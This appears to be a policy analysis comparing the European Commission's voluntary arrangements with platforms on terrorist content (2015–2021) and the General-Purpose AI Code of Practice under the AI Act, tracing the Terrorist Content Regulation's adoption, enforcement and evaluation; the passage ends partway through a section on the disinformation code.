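# The European Commission's pressure on platforms over terrorist content and the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice compared

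## The two arrangements and the law behind each

The European Commission is the executive of the European Union. It proposes EU laws, enforces some of them, and sometimes asks companies to do things that no law yet requires. From 2015 to 2018 it sought voluntary commitments from online platforms on terrorist content, and warned that it would propose a law if they did too little. In 2024 and 2025 it organised the writing of a Code of Practice that developers of general-purpose AI models, the kind behind today's chatbots, could choose to sign. The platform episode has a long record, while the AI episode is still running. Whether the first can help predict the second depends largely on what law stood behind the voluntary commitments in each case.

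The platform episode began on 3 December 2015, when the home affairs commissioner, Dimitris Avramopoulos, launched the EU Internet Forum. The news report *EU, Internet giants join forces to fight online extremism* (2015) named Google, Facebook and Twitter among the companies, which met with interior ministers and the EU police agency Europol. The European Commission's launch statement, *EU Internet Forum* (2015), described the aim as a "joint, voluntary approach" to harmful material online. The Commission published guidelines for platforms in September 2017 and a stricter recommendation in March 2018, then proposed a regulation in September 2018. According to *The European Commission's Proposal for a Regulation on Preventing the Dissemination*, an analysis in the journal eucrim, the draft let national authorities order the removal of terrorist content within one hour, with penalties of up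 to 4% of worldwide turnover for systematic failure to comply. The voluntary phase ended in 2021, when the EU adopted the binding Terrorist Content Regulation.

For AI, the law came before the Code. The AI Act, the EU's general statute on artificial intelligence, entered into force on 1 August 2024 and already contained duties for developers of general-purpose models. The Commission published the Code on 10 July 2025. According to Gil Gasiola's *Delayed, Yet Full of Promise* (2025), independent experts drew it up with more than 1,400 stakeholders, and the Act's duties would apply to new models from August 2025 and to models already on the market from August 2027. In September 2026 the Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 companies as full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI had signed only the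 safety and security chapter.

### What platforms already owed

A hosting provider is a service that stores information its users supply. The European Commission's September 2017 guidelines, *Tackling Illegal Content Online*, count social networks, video-sharing sites, online marketplaces and newspaper comment pages as hosting providers. Under Article 14 of the E-Commerce Directive of 2000, a hosting provider is not liable for illegal material a user has stored with it, provided that it does not know of the illegality and, once it does, acts "expeditiously" to remove the material or block access. In claims for damages, the provider also loses this exemption if it knew of facts that made the illegality apparent. Article 15 forbids member states from imposing a general duty on providers to monitor what users store or to look for illegal activity.

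Platforms therefore had to react, but the law allowed no general duty to search. In the guidelines, the Commission still pressed them to detect material proactively and to use automatic filters that stop known material from coming back, though most of this could only be voluntary under the law as it stood. The directive also sets no deadline in hours, and the Commission wrote that what counts as "expeditiously" depends on the type of content, the accuracy of the notice and the damage at stake.

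No EU law directly required platforms to remove terrorist content by a set deadline or to prevent its return, but they still had legal reasons to act. A platform that ignored a Europol notice about a plainly illegal video risked losing its exemption from liability, because the notice could give it knowledge of the content. The EU's Terrorism Directive of 2017 also required governments to ensure the prompt removal of public incitement to terrorism, and Germany had passed its own law on platforms that June.

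### How the Commission presses without a law

Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, amend and adopt EU laws, but normally only the Commission can propose one. A warning from the Commission therefore carries more weight than one from a minister or a member of Parliament. It still does not guarantee a law, because both institutions have to agree. The process is also slow; the terrorist content law took from September 2018 until 2021.

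In 2017, though, platforms had good reason to expect agreement, because the institutions whose votes the Commission would need were already asking it to act. In June, the heads of state and government said they expected industry to develop tools for automatic detection and removal, to be complemented by EU legislation "if necessary". The same month, Parliament urged platforms to strengthen their measures and called on the Commission to present proposals.

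The Commission also set a public date. Its September 2017 guidelines stated that they changed no law. They also said that the Commission would monitor the platforms' progress and consider further measures, "including possible legislative measures", and would complete this work by May 2018. Strictly read, the date applied to the Commission's own review and set no target for any company, but journalists treated it as an ultimatum. Agence Europe, in *Commission provides digital giants until May 2018 to improve withdrawal* (2017), reported that the Commission was prepared to legislate in 2018 if the companies' efforts remained insufficient. The Commission kept up the pressure with a recommendation in March 2018. SCL's *EU Commission Recommendation on Operational Measures to Tackle Illegal Content Online* (2018) described it as a set of operational measures to be taken before the Commission determined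 whether legislation was necessary. The recommendation included a general rule that platforms should, within one hour, assess referrals of terrorist content and remove the content where appropriate.

The European Commission's other instrument was publishing figures. The guidelines reported that platforms had removed 80 to 90 percent of the content Europol had flagged since the Forum began. Under a separate code on hate speech, platforms had gone from removing 28 percent of a sample of notified content to removing 59 percent in six months. There were large differences between platforms, and 28 percent of the removals had still taken more than a week. From this the Commission concluded that a non-regulatory approach "may produce some results".

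Such removal rates show which platforms lag behind. They are weaker evidence about terrorist content, because they cover only the items Europol chose to refer. A platform could remove nine in ten of those items and still host a great deal of terrorist content that Europol had never seen. In the written question *EU Internet Forum and content removal*, Cornelia Ernst (2017), a member of the European Parliament, asked what share of the content Europol referred had been illegal, and why the Commission counted the removals as a success of the Forum when Europol was only carrying out a task it already had by law.

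Civil liberties groups objected to the method. EDRi, an association of digital rights organisations, described it in *European Internet Forum* as piling up public relations problems for Google, Facebook and Twitter until the companies gave way. Its director at the time, Joe McNamee, complained that the initiative had no democratic legitimacy and no review process. The objection has some force, since when a company voluntarily removes a post, the user has no official order to challenge in court. Even under the 2018 draft law, redress after a referral was limited to the company's own complaints procedure, according to *The European Commission’s Proposal for a Regulation on Preventing the Dissemination*.

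### What the AI Act already requires

The European Commission's text of *Article 3* defines a general-purpose AI model as one that shows "significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many different products. The definition excludes models used only for research or prototyping before release. The company that develops such a model and places it on the EU market is its provider. The European Commission has made clear that this applies wherever the company is based, so a developer in San Francisco has the same duties as one in Paris.

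The basic duties appear in the European Commission's text of *Article 53*. A provider must:

- keep technical documentation of the model, including how it trained and tested it, and hand this to the authorities on request;
- give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limits;
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law;
- publish a summary of the content it used for training.

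Providers of free and open-source models escape the two documentation duties, unless the model poses systemic risk.

"Systemic risk" is the Act's term for large-scale harm that stems specifically from the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. The harm may affect public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, and it must be able to spread at scale through the products built on the model. Capabilities are high-impact if they match or exceed those of the most advanced models, so the threshold rises as the best models improve. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) lists the further duties of a provider whose model meets the threshold. The provider must notify the Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure against attack.

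These obligations bind a provider whether or not it has signed a code of practice, but it can choose how to demonstrate compliance. Under Article 53(4), it may rely on a code until a harmonised standard (a technical standard that the Commission has requested and recognised) is available. A provider that follows neither a code nor a standard must show "alternative adequate means of compliance" for the Commission to assess.

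The AI Office runs the system. Under the legal definition printed in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 56*, the Office is a function of the Commission, and every reference to it in the Act counts as a reference to the Commission. The Commission therefore both organised the drafting of the Code and supervises companies whether or not they sign it. It had no such supervisory role over platforms in 2017, when courts and national authorities enforced the law on illegal content and the Commission could mostly just urge platforms to act.

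### A threat and a fallback

The Commission put pressure on platforms over terrorist content by threatening a new law, whereas the AI Act already contains a fallback. Under Article 56, codes of practice had to be ready by 2 May 2025. If participants could not finish a code by 2 August 2025, or if the AI Office found it inadequate, the Commission could set common rules itself through an implementing act. The Commission adopts this binding measure after a vote by representatives of the member states, without needing Parliament to pass a new bill.

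The fallback, common rules under Article 56 of the AI Act, is faster than a new law but much narrower, because the rules may only settle how providers carry out duties the Act already imposes. The threatened law on terrorist content could create new duties, deadlines and fines, and it eventually did.

This changes what a company can hope to gain by cooperating. A platform in 2017 could reasonably think that good results might prevent legislation, or at least soften it. An AI developer in 2025 could not expect this, because the duties would apply in August whatever it did. It could still influence the text of the Code by taking part, and get a simpler way to prove compliance by signing.

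The fallback power is also of little use against a single company that refuses to sign. It applies only when there is no adequate code, and that condition largely disappeared once the Commission and the AI Board, a body of member state representatives, confirmed that the Code was adequate. The Commission must keep evaluating the Code, and the wording arguably allows a later finding of inadequacy to revive the power. A company that does not sign still has the ordinary duties and must find its own way to prove that it complies.

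The original Act also allowed the Commission to give a code "general validity within the Union", a phrase the Act did not define. *The AI Act's GPAI Code*, an article from early 2025, argued that this could turn the Code into enforceable standards for every provider, including those that had not signed. The amending regulation of July 2026, in the text from the Council of the European Union (2026), replaced the paragraph containing this power with one that omits it, but left the fallback in place.

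### Self-regulation and co-regulation

EU institutions defined both kinds of arrangement in a 2003 agreement. In the European Parliament's summary, self-regulation means that companies or associations adopt common guidelines "amongst themselves and for themselves". They write and police the rules. In co-regulation, a legislative act sets the objectives and entrusts recognised parties, such as companies or associations, with reaching them, so the law gives effect to rules drawn up with the industry.

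Neither case fits its label perfectly. The Forum was closer to self-regulation, but the companies hardly came together of their own accord, since ministers took part and the Commission published the removal rates. The Code is co-regulation, though unusually, independent experts drafted it and the companies commented. *The AI Act's GPAI Code* traces its lineage from the 2016 hate speech code through two codes on disinformation to the Digital Services Act, the EU's 2022 law on online platforms, which provided for codes in the statute itself. The paper identifies its closest precedent as the code of conduct under EU data protection law, a tool for showing compliance with existing duties. That seems right as a matter of legal design, and it makes the terrorist content commitments a rather distant precedent.

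The comparison is still useful because the Commission approached some of the same companies both times. Google joined the Forum and signed the Code, while Meta, the owner of Facebook, is not on the Commission's list of signatories. But a platform that took down videos in 2017 may have done so to avoid legislation, whereas an AI developer that documents its model in 2026 is already bound by law. It is therefore unclear whether companies' behaviour under the threat of a new law predicts how they will behave when the duties are in force and they can choose only how to show compliance.

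## 2015 to 2018: promises on terrorist content under threat of a law

The Commission's first requests were loose. When the EU Internet Forum opened in December 2015, ministers and five companies (Ask.fm, Facebook, Google, Microsoft and Twitter) agreed to restrict content that promotes terrorism and to support "counter-narratives" (material that argues against extremist propaganda). "We want swift results," Avramopoulos said in the European Commission's launch statement, but he set no date or target. The participants also discussed specific actions, but the space under both objectives is blank in the copy of the European Commission's *Launch of the EU Internet Forum* (2015) that EDRi obtained, so outsiders had no list of promises to check the companies against.

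### From requests to deadlines

A year later, a law still looked optional. In November 2016 the presidency of the Council of the European Union asked governments whether they saw "a pressing need for legislation", given "the high compliance rate by companies". It added that some companies cooperated less than others, as the French and German interior ministers had also said in a letter. In June 2017, after a series of terrorist attacks, the heads of state and government called for automatic detection tools but gave industry no deadline.

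In guidelines issued in September 2017, the Commission said that legislation might follow a review due by May 2018. It wanted platforms to detect and filter illegal content and to give users easy ways to flag it, according to its question-and-answer sheet (European Commission, 2017). The justice commissioner, Věra Jourová, gave a blunter warning: "if the tech companies don't deliver, we will do it" (Fortune, 2017).

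At the Forum's third ministerial meeting, on 6 December 2017, two commissioners repeated the warning. Avramopoulos (2017), in *Fighting terrorism online*, said he preferred voluntary cooperation and was confident it would make further measures unnecessary. But he added that the Commission would decide on such measures, including legislation, "at the latest by May next year". Julian King, the security commissioner, told the meeting, "We are not there yet," according to Fortune (2017). In the European Commission's *Fighting Terrorism Online*, he said it would now examine whether progress went "far enough and fast enough" and, if necessary, "stand ready to propose legislation".

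The requests that day were more concrete than those in 2015. Avramopoulos wanted companies to report more regularly and openly, help smaller services build detection tools and share information with Europol. He thought they could cut removal times to a few hours. He also told them that the Commission would base policy on the figures they supplied, which gave them a reason to report favourable figures. In January 2018, before another meeting with platforms, six commissioners jointly called on them to "step up and speed up their efforts", according to EU Reporter's *Removing #IllegalContent online*.

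Less than three months after Avramopoulos had spoken of a few hours, the Commission asked for one, in the European Commission's *Commission Recommendation on measures to effectively tackle illegal content online* (2018), dated 1 March. The hour for assessing and, where appropriate, removing content starts when a platform receives a referral, which is a request from Europol or a national authority to take down suspected terrorist content. The Commission also asked platforms to:

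- state in their terms of service that they will not store terrorist content;
- search for such content themselves, including with automated tools, and block attempts to post it again;
- tell the authority what they decided on each referral, and why if they left the content up.

Governments were to report on referrals, preferably every three months. If the Commission asked, companies were to provide figures on removals and response times within three months of publication. The Commission gave itself the same three months to decide whether terrorist content needed a binding law, and six months to decide on everything else.

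The Commission's press release, *A Europe that protects* (2018), made the recommendation sound firmer than it was. It said that "all companies should remove such content within one hour", without mentioning any assessment first, and that companies "will be required" to submit information, although recommendations are not binding. Andrus Ansip, the vice-president for digital policy, said in the release that platforms had shown "that self-regulation can work" but needed to react faster.

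Some governments told the Commission that they needed more than three months to judge the results of the trial, but they did not get more time. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation* (2018), its draft law on terrorist content, records that by 28 June 2018 the heads of state and government were already welcoming the Commission's intention to propose a law.

### Shared hashes and automated detection

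The companies' most visible joint project was a database of hashes. A hash is a short code that software computes from a file and that can be used to identify copies of it. Once a company has removed a terrorist video, it can add the video's hash to the database, and other companies can compare new uploads with it. Four companies committed to the project at the Forum in December 2016. As the European Commission described the arrangement, each company would review matching material against its own policies and remove it "as appropriate", so a match did not oblige a company to delete anything.

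How well this works depends on the kind of hash. With the simpler kind, the slightest change to a file, even to its format, produces a different code, and the filter misses the copy. Fingerprints built from patterns in the sound or picture catch altered copies, but they can also catch lawful material. A more basic limit, according to the European Commission's *Impact Assessment* (2018), published with the draft law, is that such filtering assumes a file is illegal wherever it appears. A reporter who posts a propaganda clip to discuss it may upload the same file that a recruiter does.

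The database held over 40,000 hashes by December 2017 and more than 80,000 by mid-2018, when 13 companies were using it. Some companies used it far more than others. These numbers do not measure how much terrorist content the companies removed with its help, and the European Commission admitted that feedback on this was limited and unsystematic.

At the December 2017 meeting, Avramopoulos announced that Facebook was at "99% automated removals", YouTube at 98 percent and Twitter at 95 percent. In a statement that the European Commission published the same day, Monika Bickert, a policy director at Facebook, made a narrower claim. She said that in 99 percent of cases where Facebook removed content related to Islamic State or al-Qaeda, it had found the content before any user flagged it. It did so "primarily" with automated systems, so people found some of it. Google's figure was closer to Avramopoulos's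 description. Machine learning had flagged 98 percent of the videos that YouTube removed for violent extremism, up from 75 percent a few months earlier.

All these percentages are shares of what the companies removed, so a platform that removed very little could still report 99 percent. The percentages also don't measure how often the systems made mistakes. The European Commission noted in 2018 that it knew of no verifiable accuracy reports or independent checks, while journalists had found cases in which the systems mistook footage from conflict zones for terrorist content.

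Facebook said that once it knew of a piece of terrorist content, it removed 83 percent of re-uploaded copies within an hour. Twitter said it removed 300,000 accounts in the first half of 2017, three quarters of them before their first tweet. The Commission counted at least 17 companies using some form of technology against terrorist content in 2018, up from only a few in 2015. But progress was uneven, and at one smaller company the share of removals that came from its own searches fell from 83 percent in late 2017 to 44 percent in the second quarter of 2018.

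The effort was also uneven across terrorist groups. VOX-Pol, an EU-funded network of academics, studied Twitter accounts between January 2017 and March 2018. Only 6 percent of those supporting Islamic State had escaped suspension, compared with 77 percent of those supporting Hayat Tahrir al-Sham, another jihadist group in Syria.

The best evidence that the large platforms became harder for Islamic State to use comes from British government analysts, whose count did not depend on the platforms' own reports. They tracked links to the group's propaganda on the twenty services that hosted the most. By early 2018, the four most affected services hosted about 80 percent fewer links than in the second quarter of 2017, while the other sixteen had barely reduced theirs. Islamic State was losing territory and producing less propaganda at the time, but that would have lowered the numbers on all twenty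 services. The contrast suggests that the four services' own efforts mattered, although some of the material may have moved to the other sixteen.

It is harder to say how much of this the Commission's threat caused, because there is no comparable case without the threat. Matt Brittin, Google's president for Europe, credited the Forum with "a vital role in driving collaboration", though he did so in a Commission press release. The companies also had other reasons to act. Some platforms had lost advertising revenue over terrorist and other illegal content, and Germany's law on social networks, which covers some terrorist offences, took effect in January 2018.

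### Europol's referrals

Europol's referral unit began work in July 2015. Its staff look for terrorist content, check it against the platform's terms and conditions, and send the company a link with an assessment. The company decides whether to remove the content. The unit had successfully referred nearly 20,000 items by December 2016, and Avramopoulos put the total at 42,000 a year later.

In March 2017 Avramopoulos (2017) reported that companies had removed about 90 percent of the content Europol had referred to them. According to the European Commission's impact assessment, companies removed 89 percent of 8,103 referred items in the last quarter of 2017, but 61 percent of 5,708 in the first quarter of 2018. The number of referred items left online rose from about 900 to about 2,200, even though Europol had referred fewer.

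Facebook, YouTube, Microsoft and Twitter still removed between 96 and 100 percent of the content referred to them, so they did not cause the fall. The Commission explained that the overall rate moved with Europol's priorities, and over three years the unit had turned its attention to small services. Micro, small and unregistered companies received 7 percent of its referrals in 2015 and 68 percent by 2018. The fall probably reflects this shift, which also means that the earlier figure of 90 percent mostly described companies that were already willing to cooperate. In the second quarter of 2018, the first full quarter after the Recommendation, the rate was 63 percent, hardly any better.

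Most companies, large and small, could not meet the one-hour target, though a few improved sharply. One company raised the share of referred content it removed within an hour from zero to 66 percent, and another raised it from 8 to 52 percent. Five companies reported that they could remove content within an hour when they used their own detection tools, and three of these could do it within a minute.

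The Commission chose one hour because Islamic State propaganda spreads quickly. British research found that a third of all links to it appear within one hour of its release, and three quarters within four hours. But the hour in the Recommendation starts when the platform receives a referral, and a referral unit may need hours or days to find an item. A platform could therefore meet the target every time and still leave propaganda online while it spreads fastest. This is largely why the Commission kept pressing for automated detection.

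### Who reported and who stayed outside

To check progress after the Recommendation, the Commission asked companies to report on a common set of indicators. It twice asked the 33 companies where it had a contact, but only 14 replied. The Forum had engaged with more than 20 companies by then, so at least six of these must have supplied no figures. The Commission did not say which, so it is hard to tell who was taking part only in name. It had already complained in the Recommendation that Forum members needed to "fully live up to their commitments" on reporting.

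Some companies published their own reports but counted different things. Twitter gave separate figures for terrorism, YouTube reported on how it enforced its rules, and Telegram, a messaging service, published a daily count of the Islamic State channels and bots it had taken down. The European Commission found that such reports rarely contained enough detail to guide policy, and that it could not compare companies.

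Even the 33 were few compared with the more than 150 companies that Europol had identified as hosting terrorist content. The British Home Office counted more than 400 platforms that Islamic State supporters had used in 2017, 145 of them new in the second half of the year. More than half of the companies on Europol's list offered file storage and sharing. Most of those were small, with a median of about 20,000 views a month.

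A few small services joined in. Justpaste.it, a site for posting text anonymously, attended the December 2017 meeting alongside Google, Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter, Snap, WordPress and Yellow. Telegram did not attend, although it mattered more than most services because Islamic State had moved much of its activity from Twitter to Telegram's closed channels. In its account of the Forum, the Commission lists Telegram only among the services it approached after the Recommendation, along with Dropbox, Mega, Baaz and Userscloud.

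The Commission gave several reasons for the gaps. It had no contact details for some services. Some companies may never have heard of its initiatives, and others may have chosen not to engage. Cost was another obstacle. One small European cloud company told the Commission that it had assigned the equivalent of half its staff to moderation, found no illegal content and had to move them back to other work. Some storage services encrypt customers' files so that even the services cannot read them, which means they cannot scan the files and have to wait for someone to send a notice.

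A threat of legislation works on companies that know about it and have something to lose in Europe, as Facebook and Google did. A file-sharing site outside the EU with a few thousand visitors may have had no lobbyists to follow the debate and little business to protect. As the large platforms improved, material moved to services like these, so the voluntary approach was weakest where the problem was growing. Avramopoulos had warned of this in 2017, when he told the three largest platforms that their own defences would be useless if smaller companies could not keep up.

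### Censorship without a law

Critics of the Forum feared that governments were having speech removed that no court had found illegal. The referral process gives this fear some basis. Under the Recommendation, an authority could ask for removal by citing either the law or the platform's terms of service, and Europol relied on the terms. A platform may forbid much that the law allows, so a police officer who cannot order the removal of a lawful post can still point out that it breaks the platform's rules. A company trying to avoid new legislation has a strong reason to agree.

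A commentary on EUbusiness similarly criticized the September 2017 guidelines, saying the Commission praised platforms for the speed and number of their removals without asking whether the content had been illegal. EuroISPA, an association of internet service providers, argued in a statement quoted by DW that small firms could not judge material whose legality depends on context, and were "trapped" between missing illegal content and "excessive censorship".

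Academics who answered the Commission's consultation in 2018 said a company that ignores a notice may face legal and financial trouble, while one that ignores a user's appeal risks little beyond occasional bad press. If they are right, a company under pressure will tend to remove too much, even if nobody asks it to.

The Commission replied that it had asked for safeguards as well as speed. In the Recommendation, it advised platforms to tell users when they removed a post and why, let them contest the decision through a "counter-notice", and restore the post if it turned out to be lawful. It also advised platforms to have people check automated decisions where the context matters. The Commission stressed that referrals were requests, which a company was free to refuse.

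These safeguards were weakest for terrorist content. The Commission saw no need to inform users, or to offer them an appeal, where content was manifestly illegal and related to serious crimes that threaten life or safety. The company would normally decide what was manifestly illegal. An authority could also ask a platform not to inform the user, for reasons of public security. The Commission wrote in its impact assessment that there was "no room for counter-notice" for terrorist propaganda. The few companies that published figures on appeals reported fewer than a hundred a year, for content of all kinds. That could mean that the companies made few mistakes, or that most users did not know they could appeal.

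Yet digital rights groups did not want the Commission to replace the voluntary arrangements with the law it was drafting. According to the European Commission's *Executive Summary of the Impact Assessment* (2018), they and the academics it consulted favoured building on the existing measures, and were particularly wary of a legal duty to search for content. Hosting companies wanted the Commission to evaluate the voluntary work first. EDRi (2019) later argued that the Commission had never properly documented the Forum's impact and had not explained why a voluntary approach was inadequate. The criticism about documentation is largely fair, because the companies supplied most of the figures and few outsiders could check them. But EDRi goes too far in saying the Commission gave no explanation, since the Commission could show that most affected services had never taken part.

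## 2018 to 2026: the threatened law is passed and other platform codes gain legal force

By the time the Commission proposed a law on terrorist content on 12 September 2018, Facebook, YouTube, Microsoft and Twitter were removing almost everything Europol referred to them. The Commission said it was going ahead because some of the companies affected had never joined the EU Internet Forum, and because hosting services as a whole were making too little progress, too slowly. Both complaints were mainly about companies other than these four, but the draft covered every hosting service offered in the EU, regardless of its size or where its owner was based.

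The European Commission expected voluntary work to continue without a law and to do some good, but it doubted that every service with terrorist content would ever take part. It also worried about conflicting national rules, since some governments had already legislated or planned to, and hosting companies shared this worry. The Commission did not exempt small companies, because it feared that terrorists would move to them.

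EDRi drew the opposite conclusion and argued that the data in the Commission's own impact assessment did not support legislation. This argument has some merit, because the largest platforms had improved without a law, and the Commission could count the companies that stayed away but did not know how much harm they did. However, it is a better argument against a broad law than against any law at all, because a company that ignores requests is unlikely to respond to more of them. The Commission's main difficulty was that it could not yet show that companies that had ignored requests would obey orders.

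### What changed between the draft and the law

The draft's central measure was the one-hour removal order. Under the Recommendation of March 2018, companies had judged referred content themselves. The draft gave that judgement to a public authority, subject to court review. This partly answered the complaint that governments were getting posts removed without any legal decision.

The draft would also have written the voluntary methods into law. Companies would have had to assess referrals quickly but could still have left the content up. They would have had to take "proactive measures" such as automated detection where appropriate, and an authority could have imposed such measures on a company that had received a final removal order. The Commission accepted that decisions to impose them might, in exceptional cases, depart from the E-Commerce Directive's ban on general monitoring. *Preventing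 the dissemination of terrorist content online* (2018), the European Parliament's summary of the draft, lists other, less contentious duties, including keeping removed material for six months and publishing yearly transparency reports.

In March 2019, while the institutions were working on the text, a gunman murdered 51 people in Christchurch, New Zealand, and streamed the attack on Facebook. Parliament still cut the draft back in April 2019, voting to delete the rules on referrals and to rule out any duty to use automated tools. It reached a deal with the Council in December 2020, and the Regulation became law in April 2021.

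The final Regulation kept the one-hour order but added some protections. An authority must normally explain the procedure to a company at least 12 hours before sending it a first order. If the company has its main EU establishment in another country, that country's authority can check the order for serious or manifest breaches of the Regulation or of fundamental rights. The Regulation also kept the fines of up to 4 percent of worldwide turnover, though national authorities impose them, not the Commission.

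Parliament and the Council changed the proactive measures most, turning them into "specific measures" that a company must take only after a national authority has found it "exposed" to terrorist content. Two final removal orders within twelve months can lead to such a finding. The company chooses the measures, and the authority cannot make it monitor everything or use automated tools. Parliament and the Council also removed referrals from the binding articles, though a recital (part of the law's explanatory introduction) confirms that authorities may still send them.

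The law required less automated detection than the Commission had asked for in its Recommendation, so a company that had refused to filter uploads in 2018 lost little on that point by waiting for the law.

### Slow governments and the first orders

The Regulation has applied since 7 June 2022. Each member state had to name the authorities that would issue orders and supervise companies, and to set penalties. In January 2023 the Commission opened infringement cases against 22 of the 27 member states for failing to do so. It had closed eleven of the cases by December. In February 2024 it sent a further warning to Ireland, Estonia, Luxembourg, Poland and Portugal, according to The Irish Times' *Ireland ‘failing to comply’ with EU regulation on spread of terrorist content* (2024). It took Bulgaria, Ireland and Portugal to the EU's Court of Justice on 18 June 2025, according to Agence Europe's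 *Bulgaria, Ireland and Portugal referred to CJEU by Commission*.

The Irish delay mattered more than most because the European companies behind TikTok, X (formerly Twitter) and Instagram are Irish. According to The Journal, an Irish news site, Ireland gave its media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, power to penalise companies only in September 2024, more than two years after the rules took effect. The Irish Examiner's *Gardaí issued first removal order under EU terrorist content regulation* reports that the Irish police issued a single removal order in 2025 and that the content was removed.

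Spain sent the first two orders on 24 April 2023, one to Telegram over a document glorifying right-wing attacks and one to the Internet Archive over an Islamic State video. Neither service had an establishment or a legal representative in the EU at the time, and both removed the content in under an hour. By the end of 2023, six countries had issued at least 349 orders, according to the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2024). Germany sent 249 of these after the Hamas attack on Israel that October, mostly to Telegram. It had started with referrals and turned to orders when it got no response.

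These early orders lend some support to the Commission's first reason for legislating. The recipients included Telegram, which had stayed away from the Forum's meeting in December 2017, and little-known file-sharing sites such as Krakenfiles, Top4Top and Catbox. At least some companies that ignored requests obeyed orders. But Meta, TikTok and X also received orders, as did Justpaste.it, which had attended the 2017 meeting, so joining the Forum had not made orders unnecessary.

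An EU-funded project called FRISCO surveyed 48 European hosting providers in a study that ended in May 2023, and found that micro and small firms still knew very little about the Regulation. Many had nobody on duty at night to meet a one-hour deadline. More than half did not moderate what users posted and said they had never come across terrorist content on their services. These findings make EDRi's doubts about a law for everyone look stronger, since many of the companies covered may never have had terrorist content on their services.

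### How well the law works

In late November 2026 the Commission adopted its evaluation of the Regulation. The Brussels Times' *EU enforces 3,400 orders to remove terrorist content in crackdown on extremism* (2026) reported that national authorities had issued more than 3,400 removal orders between July 2023 and October 2026. Over the same period they sent almost 190,000 referrals through PERCI, the Europol system that handles both orders and referrals. Figures up to April 2025 show that companies took content down after 92 percent of the orders. The Commission concluded that the rules had been effective in curbing terrorism and extremism online, according to Al Bayan's *المفوضية الأوروبية* (2026), a news report from the United Arab Emirates.

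The 92 percent is a good result if many orders went to companies that had ignored a referral, as happened in Germany. It is well above the 61 to 63 percent of Europol's referrals that companies acted on in early 2018, but the two figures cover different items and different companies. The 92 percent figure also does not measure how often companies met the one-hour deadline and, like the Forum's statistics, covers only content that an authority had found.

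*Evaluation of Implementation Act on the Regulation on Terrorist Content Online* (2026), produced for WODC, the Dutch government's research centre, is more cautious. It reports that the Dutch authority issued about 330 orders in 2024 and 2025, roughly a fifth of the EU total. Companies obeyed almost all of them within the hour, and the authority imposed no fines. But nobody had measured how much terrorist content was online before the law, so the researchers could not tell whether the total had fallen. Some terrorist content moves between platforms or into closed and encrypted channels that the Regulation does not cover. Providers with no office or representative in Europe also remain hard to reach, and they include some of the companies that had been a reason for passing the law.

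The Dutch evaluation also shows that the one-hour rule covers only a small part of the process. Staff search for content by hand, check it against the legal definition and ask the police whether an order would disrupt an investigation. The post stays up in the meantime, so, as with referrals, even a company that always obeys in time may act after the content has spread. About three quarters of what staff flag never leads to an order, because it falls short of the definition or has already disappeared.

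The Regulation contains no rules on referrals and has not replaced them. Authorities still use referrals because they are quicker and easier than removal orders, and have sent about 55 for every order. The Commission reported in 2024 that companies had become more responsive to referrals since the Regulation took effect. It gave no figures, but the claim is plausible because a company that ignores a referral now knows that an order may follow.

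This worries the EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA). For its January 2026 report, FRA interviewed 62 people, including officials, company staff and academics. Some said the prospect of an order might lead companies to delete referred posts without really assessing them. Referrals also lack the safeguards that come with orders. The sample was not representative, but the concern is reasonable because refusing a referral, though still allowed, has become riskier. Nobody had challenged an order in court by the end of 2023, according to the Commission, and nobody had objected to any of the Dutch orders by mid-2026. The researchers there found no sign that the authority was removing lawful content on any scale, but noted that no judge had yet reviewed its decisions.

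Regulators have so far used the Regulation's strongest tool, the finding of exposure, against large platforms that had cooperated. No company had received such a finding by the end of 2023. Coimisiún na Meán's *Terrorist Content Online Regulation* dates the first Irish findings, against TikTok, X and Instagram, to 13 November 2024, and the regulator made three more by October 2025. Two orders can be enough for a finding whatever a company's size, so a service with hundreds of millions of users can easily qualify. The Dutch authority had made no findings by mid-2026 because it lacked a clear method for deciding when one is justified. The researchers called this a missed opportunity.

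More than ten years after the Forum's launch, the European Commission still relied on both legislation and voluntary cooperation. In February 2026 it announced that it would consider revising the Regulation in light of the evaluation and would strengthen voluntary cooperation through the Forum.

### The hate speech code

Two other platform codes stayed voluntary. In 2025 the Commission tied them to a law that already applied, rather than replacing them with a dedicated one.

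Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube agreed the code of conduct on illegal hate speech with the Commission in May 2016. They promised to review most valid notices within 24 hours and to remove the content where necessary. Organisations across the EU tested this by sending the companies notices over several weeks and recording what happened, and the Commission published the results.

| Results published | Notices reviewed within 24 hours | Notified content removed |
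|---|---|---|
| December 2016 | 40% | 28% |
| June 2017 | 51% | 59% |
| January 2018 | 82% | 70% |
| February 2019 | 89% | 72% |
| June 2020 | 90% | 71% |
| October 2021 | 81% | 63% |
| November 2022 | 64% | 64% |

The steepest rise came in 2017, when the Commission was openly threatening to legislate on illegal content. That fits the idea that the threat worked, although Germany was passing its own law on platforms at the same time. The later decline is harder to explain this way, because rates fell while the EU was negotiating and adopting the Digital Services Act. Companies may have felt less need to impress once a law was certain. But more companies, including TikTok, had joined by then, and the notices differed from round to round, so the decline may partly reflect a different sample. A low removal rate can also mean that many notices were wrong.

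On 20 January 2025 the Commission recognised a revised version of the code under the Digital Services Act. X, YouTube, TikTok and Meta's platforms signed it. The companies now promise to review at least two thirds of the notices from designated monitoring organisations within 24 hours.

TikTok's results came out in April 2026. According to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published TikTok's assessment under Code of Conduct* (2026), the company received 362 notices, 241 of them valid. It reviewed about nine in ten within 24 hours, well above the target. It removed 84 percent of the content reported through designated channels, but only 68 percent of that reported through ordinary ones. Ordinary users may therefore get worse service than the test organisations, although the two groups may have reported different kinds of posts. One company's results cannot show whether legal recognition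 has made a difference.

### Leaving the disinformation code

Disinformation is mostly legal, so a code against it has to rely on measures other than deletion. In a 2018 code, Facebook, Google and Twitter promised, among other things, to make political advertising more transparent and to cut off advertising revenue to sites that spread false claims. After the Commission found the code too vague and too hard to monitor, 34 signatories agreed a much more detailed version in June 2022. It added commitments on working with fact-checkers and giving researchers access to data. By then the signatories knew the code was meant to work alongside the Digital Services Act.

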